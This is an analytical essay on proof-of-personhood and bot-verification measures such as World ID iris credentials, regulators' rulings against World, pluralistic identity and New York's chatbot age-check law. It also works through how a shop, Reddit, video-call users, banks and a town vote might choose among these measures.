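Tracing agents to a person provides only weak accountability if the person remains anonymous. World's product chief, Tiago Sada, says the badge shows that someone is real and unique, and adds that websites can still block people they suspect of bad faith (eWeek's *Sam Altman-Backed Startup Aims to Verify Humans Behind AI Transactions*). With AgentKit, Shambaugh's project could have blocked MJ Rathbun's operator and any new agents the operator registered with the same World ID. But Shambaugh still wouldn't have had a name to put in a complaint, which the European Commission's guidance on agents aims to provide.

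Even when the person behind an agent is known, it may be unclear who must pay for the agent's mistake. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. If Marta's agent paid a €400 deposit when she had authorised only €40, her record would show the limit, but a court would have to use general legal rules to divide the loss between her, the restaurant and the agent's provider.

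Accountability is also a poor substitute where the person's own presence matters. Someone on a dating app wants to talk to the other person, not to software that person has authorised. The moderator in DiResta's group chat removed an agent even though everyone knew whose it was. An examiner needs the candidate's own answers, and the finance employee at Arup needed to know whether the chief on the screen was really there.

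Some products now check for presence at such moments. On Zoom, people who pass World's check get a blue badge, which signals that they are human and are who they claim to be. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, says companies can reserve the check for sensitive calls. The check would make a fraud like the one at Arup harder, though a badge can't show whether the person is reading out an AI's words. Docusign is adding a check that a human, not an agent, authorised a particular signature, according to *How World ID’s Biggest Upgrade Replaces Device Trust With Human Continuity*.

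Idena's paid participants attended every session and solved the puzzles themselves, but operators controlled their accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore distinguish between keeping out bots and keeping out people who are made to act like bots. A check when the person makes a decision, like Docusign's, comes closer to the second aim if it shows them exactly what they are approving. It will work better for an occasional contract than for an agent's hundreds of daily actions, which most people would soon approve without reading.

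## What personhood checks cost in privacy, anonymity and access

Most people who go through a personhood check are honest, and they bear most of the burden. They hand over personal data, lose some of their freedom to keep separate identities, and sometimes can't pass the check.

### What World collects and keeps

The fullest official account of an enrolment comes from Bavaria, where World has its European subsidiary. The state's data protection authority investigated the project from April 2023 to December 2024. Its published decision, BayLDA (2025), describes what World collected at the time:

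- The Orb photographed the person's face and eyes. It deleted the pictures afterwards unless the person agreed to let World use them for product development.
- The Orb calculated an iris code, which World intended to keep, whole or in pieces, for as long as the project lasted.
- World put the person's public key on a blockchain.
- Each time someone used a World ID, World received their network address.

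The iris code is the most sensitive of these because nobody can change their irises. BayLDA thinks a sharp enough social media photo could yield a code close enough to find a match. World replied that generating such a code requires the Orb's special cameras and an algorithm that outsiders don't have.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner's office (PCPD) says its staff made ten covert visits to World's premises and later entered six sites with warrants. In May 2024 it ordered the project to stop, partly because World could keep face and iris images for up to ten years to train AI.

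### What regulators objected to

Regulators have also penalised much lighter checks, as the French fines over reCAPTCHA show, but they have gone further against World:

| Place and date | Main legal objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, March 2024 | Poor information, data from minors, no way to withdraw consent | Emergency ban, then a binding commitment to stop |
| Bavaria, December 2024 | No valid consent to storing iris codes, no right to deletion, weak security | Orders to delete codes and change the system; World said it would appeal |
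| Brazil, January 2025 | Payment undermines free consent | Ban on paying for scans, which the regulator upheld |
| Kenya, May 2025 | No adequate impact assessment, and consent obtained through payment | High Court order to delete the data |

Spain's regulator banned World under an emergency power in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that lets one country act alone for up to three months. World sued, and its data protection officer accused the regulator of getting around the normal EU procedure, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator’s ban in court*. IAPP's *Spain's National Court backs AEPD's Worldcoin decision* (2024) reports that the court backed the regulator within days. In June the company made a legally binding commitment to suspend its activity in Spain, according to the law firm Letslaw.

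Bavaria's decision matters more because it applies throughout the EU. World had asked people for consent to create an iris code and compare it with earlier ones. To keep the code afterwards, it relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that needs no consent if an organisation's reasons outweigh the person's rights. People could therefore withdraw consent only between ticking a box in the app and finishing at the Orb, a period that might last a few minutes.

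World argued that enrolment was voluntary and that storing the codes protected online services from fraud. BayLDA answered that only registration was voluntary, and that permanently storing biometric data required explicit consent. It also reprimanded World for storing the codes as plain text in a database until May 2024. World had pointed to its encryption and access controls, but these did not protect the codes from someone who got into the database.

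The orders require World to delete the codes and pieces it collected up to 13 December 2024, ask for explicit consent, and let people delete their data. Missing every deadline would cost €440,000, not counting any later fine. But the deadlines start only once the decision is final. The company said it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). It is unclear whether a court has ruled.

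Payment weakened World's claim that people had consented freely. Brazil and Kenya objected to it, and BayLDA wrote that the rewards, together with the lack of any way to withdraw, gave the impression that World wanted to buy people's iris codes. World is now phasing out the rewards, which should answer this objection for new users, but not the objection to keeping their codes without consent.

Enforcement can also leave people with a credential that nobody maintains. Spain's regulator fined the identity company Yoti €950,000 over biometric data, and Yoti decided to halt its digital ID app there from 10 September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that existing users could keep the app but would get no updates. A successful appeal could bring the app back.

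### Whether a split iris code is personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about someone who is identified or could be. World argued that its iris codes fell outside the law because it didn't attach them to names, and that splitting them removed any remaining doubt. BayLDA rejected this argument for two reasons.

One reason was that World could put the pieces back together. When BayLDA examined the system, World's subsidiary and a subsidiary of Tools for Humanity held the pieces. Both took instructions from the World Foundation and used Amazon's cloud. BayLDA conceded that its conclusion might be different if an independent body held some of the pieces on its own authority. World has since given the pieces to universities and an outside company, so this reason is probably weaker now, unless those bodies still act on the foundation's instructions.

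The other reason applies no matter who holds the pieces. The system exists to recognise people who come back, so BayLDA considered it contradictory to say that the data identifies nobody. World can use the pieces to single out a returning person even if nobody rebuilds the code.

In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data under a pseudonym isn't personal data for every holder, because some holders have no reasonable way to identify anyone. A university that holds one random-looking piece of a split code could rely on that ruling. The foundation would find that harder, since it runs the system that tells enrolled people from new ones. Split codes are therefore probably personal data for World, but perhaps not for each body that holds a piece.

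If so, people have a right to deletion, and someone who uses it can enrol again. World told BayLDA that this would defeat the purpose of the system. Cancelling the old credential at the same time would reduce the damage, because the person would still hold only one and would have to visit an Orb again. But they could still return to a forum that had banned them or sign a petition twice.

### The loss of separate identities

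Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argued in a June 2025 blog post that limiting each person to one identity could still do harm even if World solved all these problems. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* notes that he was criticising systems that already use zero-knowledge proofs.

Many people have more than one account on the same service. Alice might use one forum account to discuss gardening under her own name, another to ask about an illness, and a third to complain about her employer. If the forum allows only one account per person, all her posts appear under one pseudonym, and a recognisable photo of her garden could reveal that she wrote them. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this because they only stop people from linking her accounts at different services. The forum could allow each person three unconnected accounts, as Adler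 and colleagues suggest, but the forum decides whether to do so.

The limit also makes coercion easier. Crypto News Australia's *Buterin Warns ZK-Wrapped IDs Aren’t Enough, Advocates ‘Pluralistic Identity’ for True Privacy* lists this risk among Buterin's main points. His example is the American government's demand that foreign students make their social media accounts public when they apply for visas. At present, someone under pressure can show an official a harmless account and keep quiet about another. Alice can't do this if the official knows that the forum gives each person only one account, and if it gives each person three, the official can ask for all three. Protecting her secret with a committee of computers doesn't help, because the official can make her open the app and log in.

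One alternative is to charge for each identity, which Buterin calls "proof of wealth". Coinlive reports that he considers it insufficient for many uses and thinks the ideal lies between this and proof of personhood, with the total cost rising as the square of the number of identities. If one identity cost $1, three would cost $9 and a thousand would cost $1 million, so an ordinary user could afford a few spare pseudonyms but an attacker couldn't afford thousands. But to charge this way, a system must track how many identities each person already has, which again requires a reliable way to count people.

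Buterin therefore settles for "pluralistic identity", according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says pluralistic ZK digital IDs are the 'best realistic solution'*. People would prove their personhood through several kinds of issuer, such as states, biometric companies and circles of acquaintances, with no single issuer in control. DL News presents this as a way to give users choice and protect them from overreach. An official could never be sure that someone had shown every credential, and a person wrongly rejected by one issuer could try another.

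The drawback is a less exact count. In the earlier petition example, 200 people with five credentials each produced 9% of the signatures. The extra influence would also go to the wrong people, since someone with two passports and many friends could collect several credentials while a stateless person with few contacts might get none. A benefit that pays each person a fixed sum could hardly use such a system. The system might not last either. Services have to vet each issuer they accept, so they have a reason to accept only the biggest, and if most did, people would again have one identity each.

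Adler and colleagues also want several issuers. They differ from Buterin mainly over a person's extra credentials, which they consider a tolerable flaw and he considers protection.

Adler and colleagues defend personhood credentials by arguing that the alternative may be worse. They warn that without a private way to limit fake accounts, institutions may build systems that link people's legal identities to a complete record of what they do online. They cite a Chinese proposal for a national system that would link online activity to legal identities. This argument is convincing for a service that would otherwise require a passport scan, but much weaker for a forum where users now don't have to prove anything.

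### Who can't pass

Each method excludes different people. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Chip passports in circulation would cover only about one person in eight. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, estimated in 2023 that 54% of the world's population owned a smartphone, so requiring one would have excluded nearly half of humanity. These groups probably overlap a good deal, so letting people choose between a passport and an app helps less than it appears to.

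Aniridia, a condition in which people are born with little or no iris, affects only about one person in 40,000 to 100,000. Many more people have eyes that a camera can't read well, and others live far from the nearest Orb.

Errors can exclude far more people than that. If a service has 50 million honest users and its check wrongly rejects 2% of them, one million people fail. If failures were purely random, a second attempt would leave only 20,000 people excluded. But some people fail every time, for example because of worn fingerprints or an eye condition. If 250,000 of the million always fail, about 261,000 people would still be excluded after a second attempt, and a third would be useless for nearly all of them.

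The 261,000 people shut out need another way in. If staff spent ten minutes on each person, the work would take 43,500 hours, or about 24 people working full time for a year. A service with 50 million users can probably afford that. The harder problem is keeping out attackers, who will use the same route.

The harm to each excluded person depends on how many services use the same check. BayLDA pointed out that if World ID became a standard requirement, someone the system mistook for an existing user could lose access to every service that required it. Failing one website's check is a nuisance, but the same error would be serious if it shut someone out of banking, job applications and public consultations. This is another reason to have several issuers.

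### How a chatbot law leads to checks on adults

Checks also tend to spread beyond their original purpose, which critics call function creep. New York's S9051B is an example of how a chatbot law can end up requiring people to prove something about themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

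The law lists twelve "unsafe" features that chatbots may not offer to minors. The first is output suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or capable of human emotions. Others include flattery, encouraging self-harm, voicing personal opinions, and using personal information the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) affects adults as well as minors. It defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows is under 18, but it also forbids an operator to offer the listed features to anyone else unless it has used an approved method to determine that the person isn't a covered minor. An operator therefore can't avoid the duty by not asking users' ages. The law firm Fox Rothschild reads this as a shift to active age checks. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business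 Council of New York State had complained that an earlier version would put an age gate in front of every user.

*New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that operators can avoid age checks by removing, for everyone in New York, the features that would require them. Adults lose nothing when the feature is one nobody needs, such as encouraging self-harm. The pressure to check ages comes from features that adults value. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to remember last week's conversation about their diabetes will probably have to prove that they are an adult.

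The law is likely to affect ordinary assistants as well as companion apps, because it covers generative AI systems that hold a continuing conversation. No court or regulator seems to have settled this yet, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Emma, the shoe shop's assistant, is exempt if limited to discussing the shop's business.

Until the Attorney General issues detailed rules, operators may not accept a user's own claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one way to check age, use the information only for that check and delete it immediately, unless another law requires them to keep it. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that one method must not rely on a government document, but the law's text also allows that method to use one if the user stays anonymous to the operator. An operator could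 therefore offer only a passport scan and a face scan, although a zero-knowledge proof of age would reveal less than either. A credential that proves only personhood wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show that the user is an adult.

Supporters can reply that a rule protecting only minors requires some way to identify them, and that people can easily lie when asked to declare their own age. In a 2025 survey cited by Popular AI, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. The deletion rule limits what operators do with the data, but not where they use the check. With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a cautious operator has good reason to check everyone, and once it has paid for an age check, it can easily add it to other services.

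### What each measure reveals

| Measure | What it reveals | To whom | Can the person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a bot | That the operator uses AI | Anyone who deals with the bot | Nothing to undo, since it reveals nothing about them |
| CAPTCHA with behaviour scoring | Details of the device, browser and movements | The scoring company and the website | Partly, by clearing cookies, but not what the browser has already sent |
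| Privacy Pass token | Which device asked; that some device passed | The attester; the website | Mostly, by changing devices |
| Passport scan | Name, face, date of birth and document number | The website or its supplier | No, since a new passport changes only the number |
| Credential from a passport chip | The same details at enrolment; a pseudonym afterwards | The issuer; each service | The credential can expire, but the issuer may keep records |
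| Iris credential | Face and irises at enrolment; a pseudonym afterwards | The Orb and the holders of the split codes; each service | They can give up the credential but not change their irises, and deletion is in dispute |
| Vouching | Who knows whom, and sometimes a video | Other members, or everyone | They can leave, but others may keep copies |
| Physical gathering | That they were there | Organisers and other attendees | The credential expires, but people may remember them |
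| Face scan for age | Face and estimated age | The checking company, and perhaps the operator | Only if the company really deletes the scan |
| AI agent registered in AgentBook | Which agents share an owner | Services that look up the agent | They can stop using the agent, but services may keep the link |

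## Choosing measures for a particular service

A service can put its users through an expensive check and still not learn what it needed to know. This order of decisions makes that less likely:

1. Decide which question needs an answer: authorship (did a machine write this?), personhood (is a person behind the account?), uniqueness (does each person count once?) or accountability (who answers for it?). If two of them matter, treat them separately.
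2. Estimate the harm from a wrong answer in each direction. Multiply the number of bots or duplicates that would get through by the damage each does. Then multiply the number of honest people the check would turn away by what each of them loses.
3. Among the measures that answer the question well enough, choose the one that reveals least about people. Sometimes no measure is worth its cost.
4. Before launch, set one figure that would show the measure is working and another for how many honest people it may turn away.

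The third step depends on what each measure can show:

| Measure | Authorship | Personhood | Uniqueness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on a bot | Yes, if the operator is honest | No | No | Only if it names the operator |
| Signed bot request | Yes | No | No | The company that runs the bot |
| Text classifier | Probably, on long texts | No | No | No |
| CAPTCHA | No | Weakly, since software and hired solvers pass | No | No |
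| Passkey or device attestation | No | Weakly, since it shows a device, not who is using it | No | No |
| Personhood credential, one issuer | No | Someone enrolled | Yes, if the issuer's checks hold | No |
| Code posted to each registered resident | No | Someone on the register | Yes, unless people pass codes on | Only if the sender keeps a list |
| Live face match with an earlier scan | No | Yes, at that moment | Only if each person could enrol once | Only if the scan is tied to a name |
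| Identity document | No | Yes, if it is genuine | Mostly | Yes |
| Delegation record for an agent | Yes | A person gave permission | Only if the service counts by person | Yes, if it names the person |

### A customer-service bot

A customer who opens a shop's chat window wants to know whether a machine is answering. The shop already knows, because it runs the bot, so nobody has to prove anything. It can tell customers with a notice, which many laws require anyway, without collecting any data from them.

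If the notice is missing, a customer may mistake a bot's recommendation for a person's and trust it. An unnecessary notice takes the customer a second to read and may reduce the shop's sales, though probably by less than in Luo and colleagues' experiment with sales calls.

The shop could aim for 95% of customers to know afterwards that an AI answered them. Testing 20 customers can reveal a bad notice, but it is too few to confirm that a notice is good. If 19 of them know, the share among all customers could be from about 75% to nearly 100%. If 190 out of 200 know, the range narrows to between 91% and 98%. The shop should also count how many customers ask for a human and give up before reaching one.

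A biometric check would be a mistake here. Suppose the shop also employs 50 people to answer chats, and customers keep accusing them of being bots, as clients of the Indian crisis helpline did. The shop has all 50 employees' irises scanned and puts a "verified human" badge beside their replies. The badge shows that an employee is a real person, but not that the employee wrote the reply. Customers also still have to trust the shop, because it decides which replies carry the badge. The shop could instead have labelled each reply "AI" or "staff" from its own records, without asking employees for a scan they may not feel free to refuse.

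### A discussion forum

Reddit has been unusually clear that it wants to check for personhood. In Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, asks whether there is "actually a human using Reddit right now", whatever tools that person uses. Reddit leaves rules about authorship to its individual communities, which can ban AI-written posts, as Change My View does.

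Huffman announced the main measures on 25 March 2026:

- Permitted bots carry an "[App]" label. The labels were due to appear on account profiles from 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).
- Reddit may ask an account to show that a person is behind it if the account behaves like a bot, for example by posting too fast.
- Users get easier ways to report suspected bots, and Reddit also takes account of comments that accuse an account of being one.

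Most people never face Reddit's check, but it is hardly optional for those who do, because Reddit may restrict an account that fails. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit started with Face ID and passkeys, which are login keys that people unlock on their own device, and was still considering World ID. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (November 2026) lists World ID among the options, so Reddit may have added it since. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* reports that Reddit calls government identity checks its "least preferred" method and uses them only where the law requires them. Reddit has required British users to provide an identity document or a selfie since 2025, but FIDO Alliance's *Reddit implements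 mandatory ID verification for UK users under Online Safety Act* describes that as an age check.

Checking only suspicious accounts makes sense for a site as large as Reddit. It had 121.4 million daily users in late 2025, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). If it checked them all and wrongly rejected 1%, about 1.2 million people would be locked out or need help. Many users said they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory. Others feared that people would report accounts with unpopular opinions as bots to force a check on them. Huffman described no specific safeguard against that in his post.

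Reddit doesn't seem to have published how many accounts it has checked, how many failed or how many users left because of the checks. It says it removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, but PPC Land points out that it was already doing so before the new measures. The number of removals is also a poor measure of success, because it rises both when detection improves and when more bots arrive.

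A passkey shows only that "a human probably did something", in Reddit's words. Novaknown argues that the University of Zurich's bots would have passed the new check because researchers were behind them. That is probably right, since one researcher could have unlocked a phone for all 13 active accounts. A limit of one account per person would have required 13 people, and a limit of three, which would leave ordinary users some spare pseudonyms, would have required five.

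### Where a label can't protect a vote

Reddit's rankings depend on uniqueness, because they are meant to show how many people liked a post. Brands now plant posts on Reddit so that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini will mention their products, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). A false ranking can therefore mislead people who never visit the site. Novaknown, a little-known news site, found these advertised prices on 2 November 2026:

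| What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|
| An upvote | $0.02 |
| A comment from an established account | $0.20 |
| A new Reddit account | $0.093 |
| An account registered in 2022 | $0.555 |

At those prices, 20 upvotes cost 40 cents, and Novaknown says that 20 are enough to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. Preventing this requires checking that each account belongs to a different person, but the "[App]" label only discloses bots. Vote sellers have no reason to register their accounts as bots, and even if they did, readers would see only the vote total, not a label beside each vote. Some of the votes may also come from people paid to click, whose accounts wouldn't need a label.

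If every vote required a personhood credential, and credentials cost $20 each, the first 20 votes would cost $400. But the buyer could reuse the credentials, and after a thousand posts the cost would be back to 40 cents per post. Reddit would therefore need to limit how often each person's vote counts, as well as check that voters are different people. Requiring credentials would also take the vote away from most Reddit users, who don't have one. A more proportionate rule would keep voting open and ask for proof of uniqueness only when a post attracts a suspicious burst of votes.

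The price of an upvote would be a good measure of success for Reddit. It could buy votes on test posts every month, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did on other platforms, and record the price and how many votes remain. It might aim to raise the price tenfold in a year. To measure the effect on honest users, it could publish how many accounts fail the check and later win an appeal, and how many people abandon their accounts when asked to take it.

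### Video calls

An employee who receives a payment order on a video call needs to know who is giving it. A fraudster is also a human being, so proof of personhood alone would not have saved the employee at Arup. World ID for Zoom goes further by comparing faces. According to Zoom (2026), it works like this:

1. The participant enrols once at an Orb, which photographs their face as well as their irises.
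2. On joining a call, they take a selfie in World's app.
3. The app compares the selfie, the Orb's photograph and a frame of the live video.
4. If all three match, a "Verified Human" badge appears on their video.

Companies can choose whether to use the check, but a host can require it before anyone enters, and participants can ask someone to take it during a call. Abrams reports that the check became generally available in October 2026 after a limited test that began in April.

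The check should catch a deepfake of the finance chief, because the video wouldn't match the enrolled person's face. But as Zoom describes it, the check compares faces and doesn't verify the name on the screen. A stranger with their own World ID could probably join under the chief's name, show their own face and still get a badge. A colleague who knows the chief would notice, but a new employee or an outside supplier might not. To prevent this, a company would have to record which World ID belongs to which employee.

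Few people can take the check yet. World had roughly 1,500 active Orbs worldwide in April, according to The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman's World* (2026), and Axios put the number of users in North America at about 1.1 million. Zoom also offers products that look for signs of manipulation in the video itself. Zoom and World say these products are becoming unreliable as fakes improve. That is plausible, but World benefits if customers believe it. Neither company seems to have published how many frauds the check has stopped or how often it rejects the right person. For now, claims about its accuracy and privacy rest on the vendors' own statements.

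The employee can confirm the request more simply and directly by hanging up and calling the chief back on a number from the company's own directory. Suppose a company handles 1,000 payment requests a year by video, and each call back takes five minutes. The calls would take about 83 hours a year, which costs $5,000 at $60 an hour. The Next Web puts the average loss from a corporate deepfake fraud at more than $500,000, so calling back would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss every 100 years. It also requires no new personal data. For the largest payments, a company could add a second approver or the World check, in case someone has taken over the chief's phone.

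The company can test the rule by staging fraudulent requests, with the goal that none results in a payment. If 20 staged attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, so the tests need to continue. The company should also limit delays, for example by requiring that 99% of genuine payments go out the same day.

### Banks

World launched a product for banks and other financial firms in October 2026. Its four design partners, according to Abrams, are OpenExchange, Bain Capital, VanEck Funds and Outtake. None of them is a bank. Jeff John Roberts writes in Nusca's newsletter that Bain Capital and VanEck "are adopting" the technology, but a design partner may only be helping to shape it. Financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees.

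World's other partners are also mostly at an early stage:

| Company | What World ID is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| VanEck | Verifying employees with an Orb in the office | Test, April 2026 |
| Docusign | Showing that a human is behind a signature | Test, April 2026 |
| Tinder | Showing that a person is behind a dating profile | Voluntary check, with a Japanese pilot expanding to the US in April 2026 |
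| Zoom | Matching a face on a call with an enrolled person | Generally available, October 2026 |

None of these companies seems to have published results on fraud, bots or users who dropped out.

A bank opening an account must find out the customer's legal identity, which a personhood credential is designed to hide. The credential therefore can't replace the document check, and adding an iris scan would collect more data without establishing that identity. The credential could be more useful later, when a customer's AI agent tries to move money, but the bank would then also need a delegation record that sets a limit and identifies the customer by name. Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* reports similar doubts among observers about whether a system built around consumers and cryptocurrency can suit heavily regulated industries.

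A bank that still wants to try the product should run it beside its existing checks for several months. It could then count how many frauds only the new check caught, and how many customers gave up because of it. If the new check catches nothing that the old ones missed, the bank has no reason to keep the extra data.

### A public consultation or online vote

Many consultations don't need to count people. If a council wants to know what is wrong with a proposed bus route, a good objection is equally useful whether it comes from one person or a thousand, and whether or not AI helped to write it. The council can accept anonymous comments, group duplicates and avoid reporting totals as public opinion.

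When the total decides something, each person must count once. No government seems to have published results from a consultation that used personhood credentials, so the harm has to be estimated from prices. Suppose a town of 40,000 people holds an online vote on closing a street to cars. Of 6,000 votes, 3,120 are in favour and 2,880 against, a margin of 240. An opponent needs 241 extra votes to reverse the result:

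| What the town requires for each vote | Lowest reported price | Cost of 241 votes |
|---|---|---|
| An email address | $1.37 | $330 |
| A World ID | $30 | $7,230 |

A shop owner who expects to lose customers might pay $330, and perhaps even $7,230. A World ID also doesn't show where the voter lives, so someone on another continent could vote once. The town could ask for proof of residence as well, but requiring a World ID would still exclude residents who can't or won't visit an Orb. If 5% of the town couldn't get one, that would be 2,000 people, more than eight times the margin.

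The town can do better by using its existing register of residents and posting everyone on it a code that works for one vote. Voters don't give the town any new personal data. The website must store the votes separately from the list of who received which code, or the town could find out how people voted. Residents who have no fixed address or never received the letter need a desk at the town hall where staff can check them against the register.

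Afterwards, the town could ask a random sample of 300 people whose codes were used whether they voted. If all 300 say yes, fewer than about 1% of the votes were probably stolen, or 60 votes, which is too few to reverse a margin of 240. The town should announce before voting starts that it will repeat the vote if the estimated number of stolen votes could change the result. It should also limit how many residents can be excluded, such as 1% unable to vote after asking for help.

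The sample wouldn't reveal people who had willingly sold their codes, because they could say that they had voted. Personhood credentials have the same weakness, and with either method an employer or relative could watch someone vote at home. A polling booth makes it much harder to sell a vote or watch someone cast one, because nobody else can see the ballot, so a binding vote with a lot at stake should still take place there.
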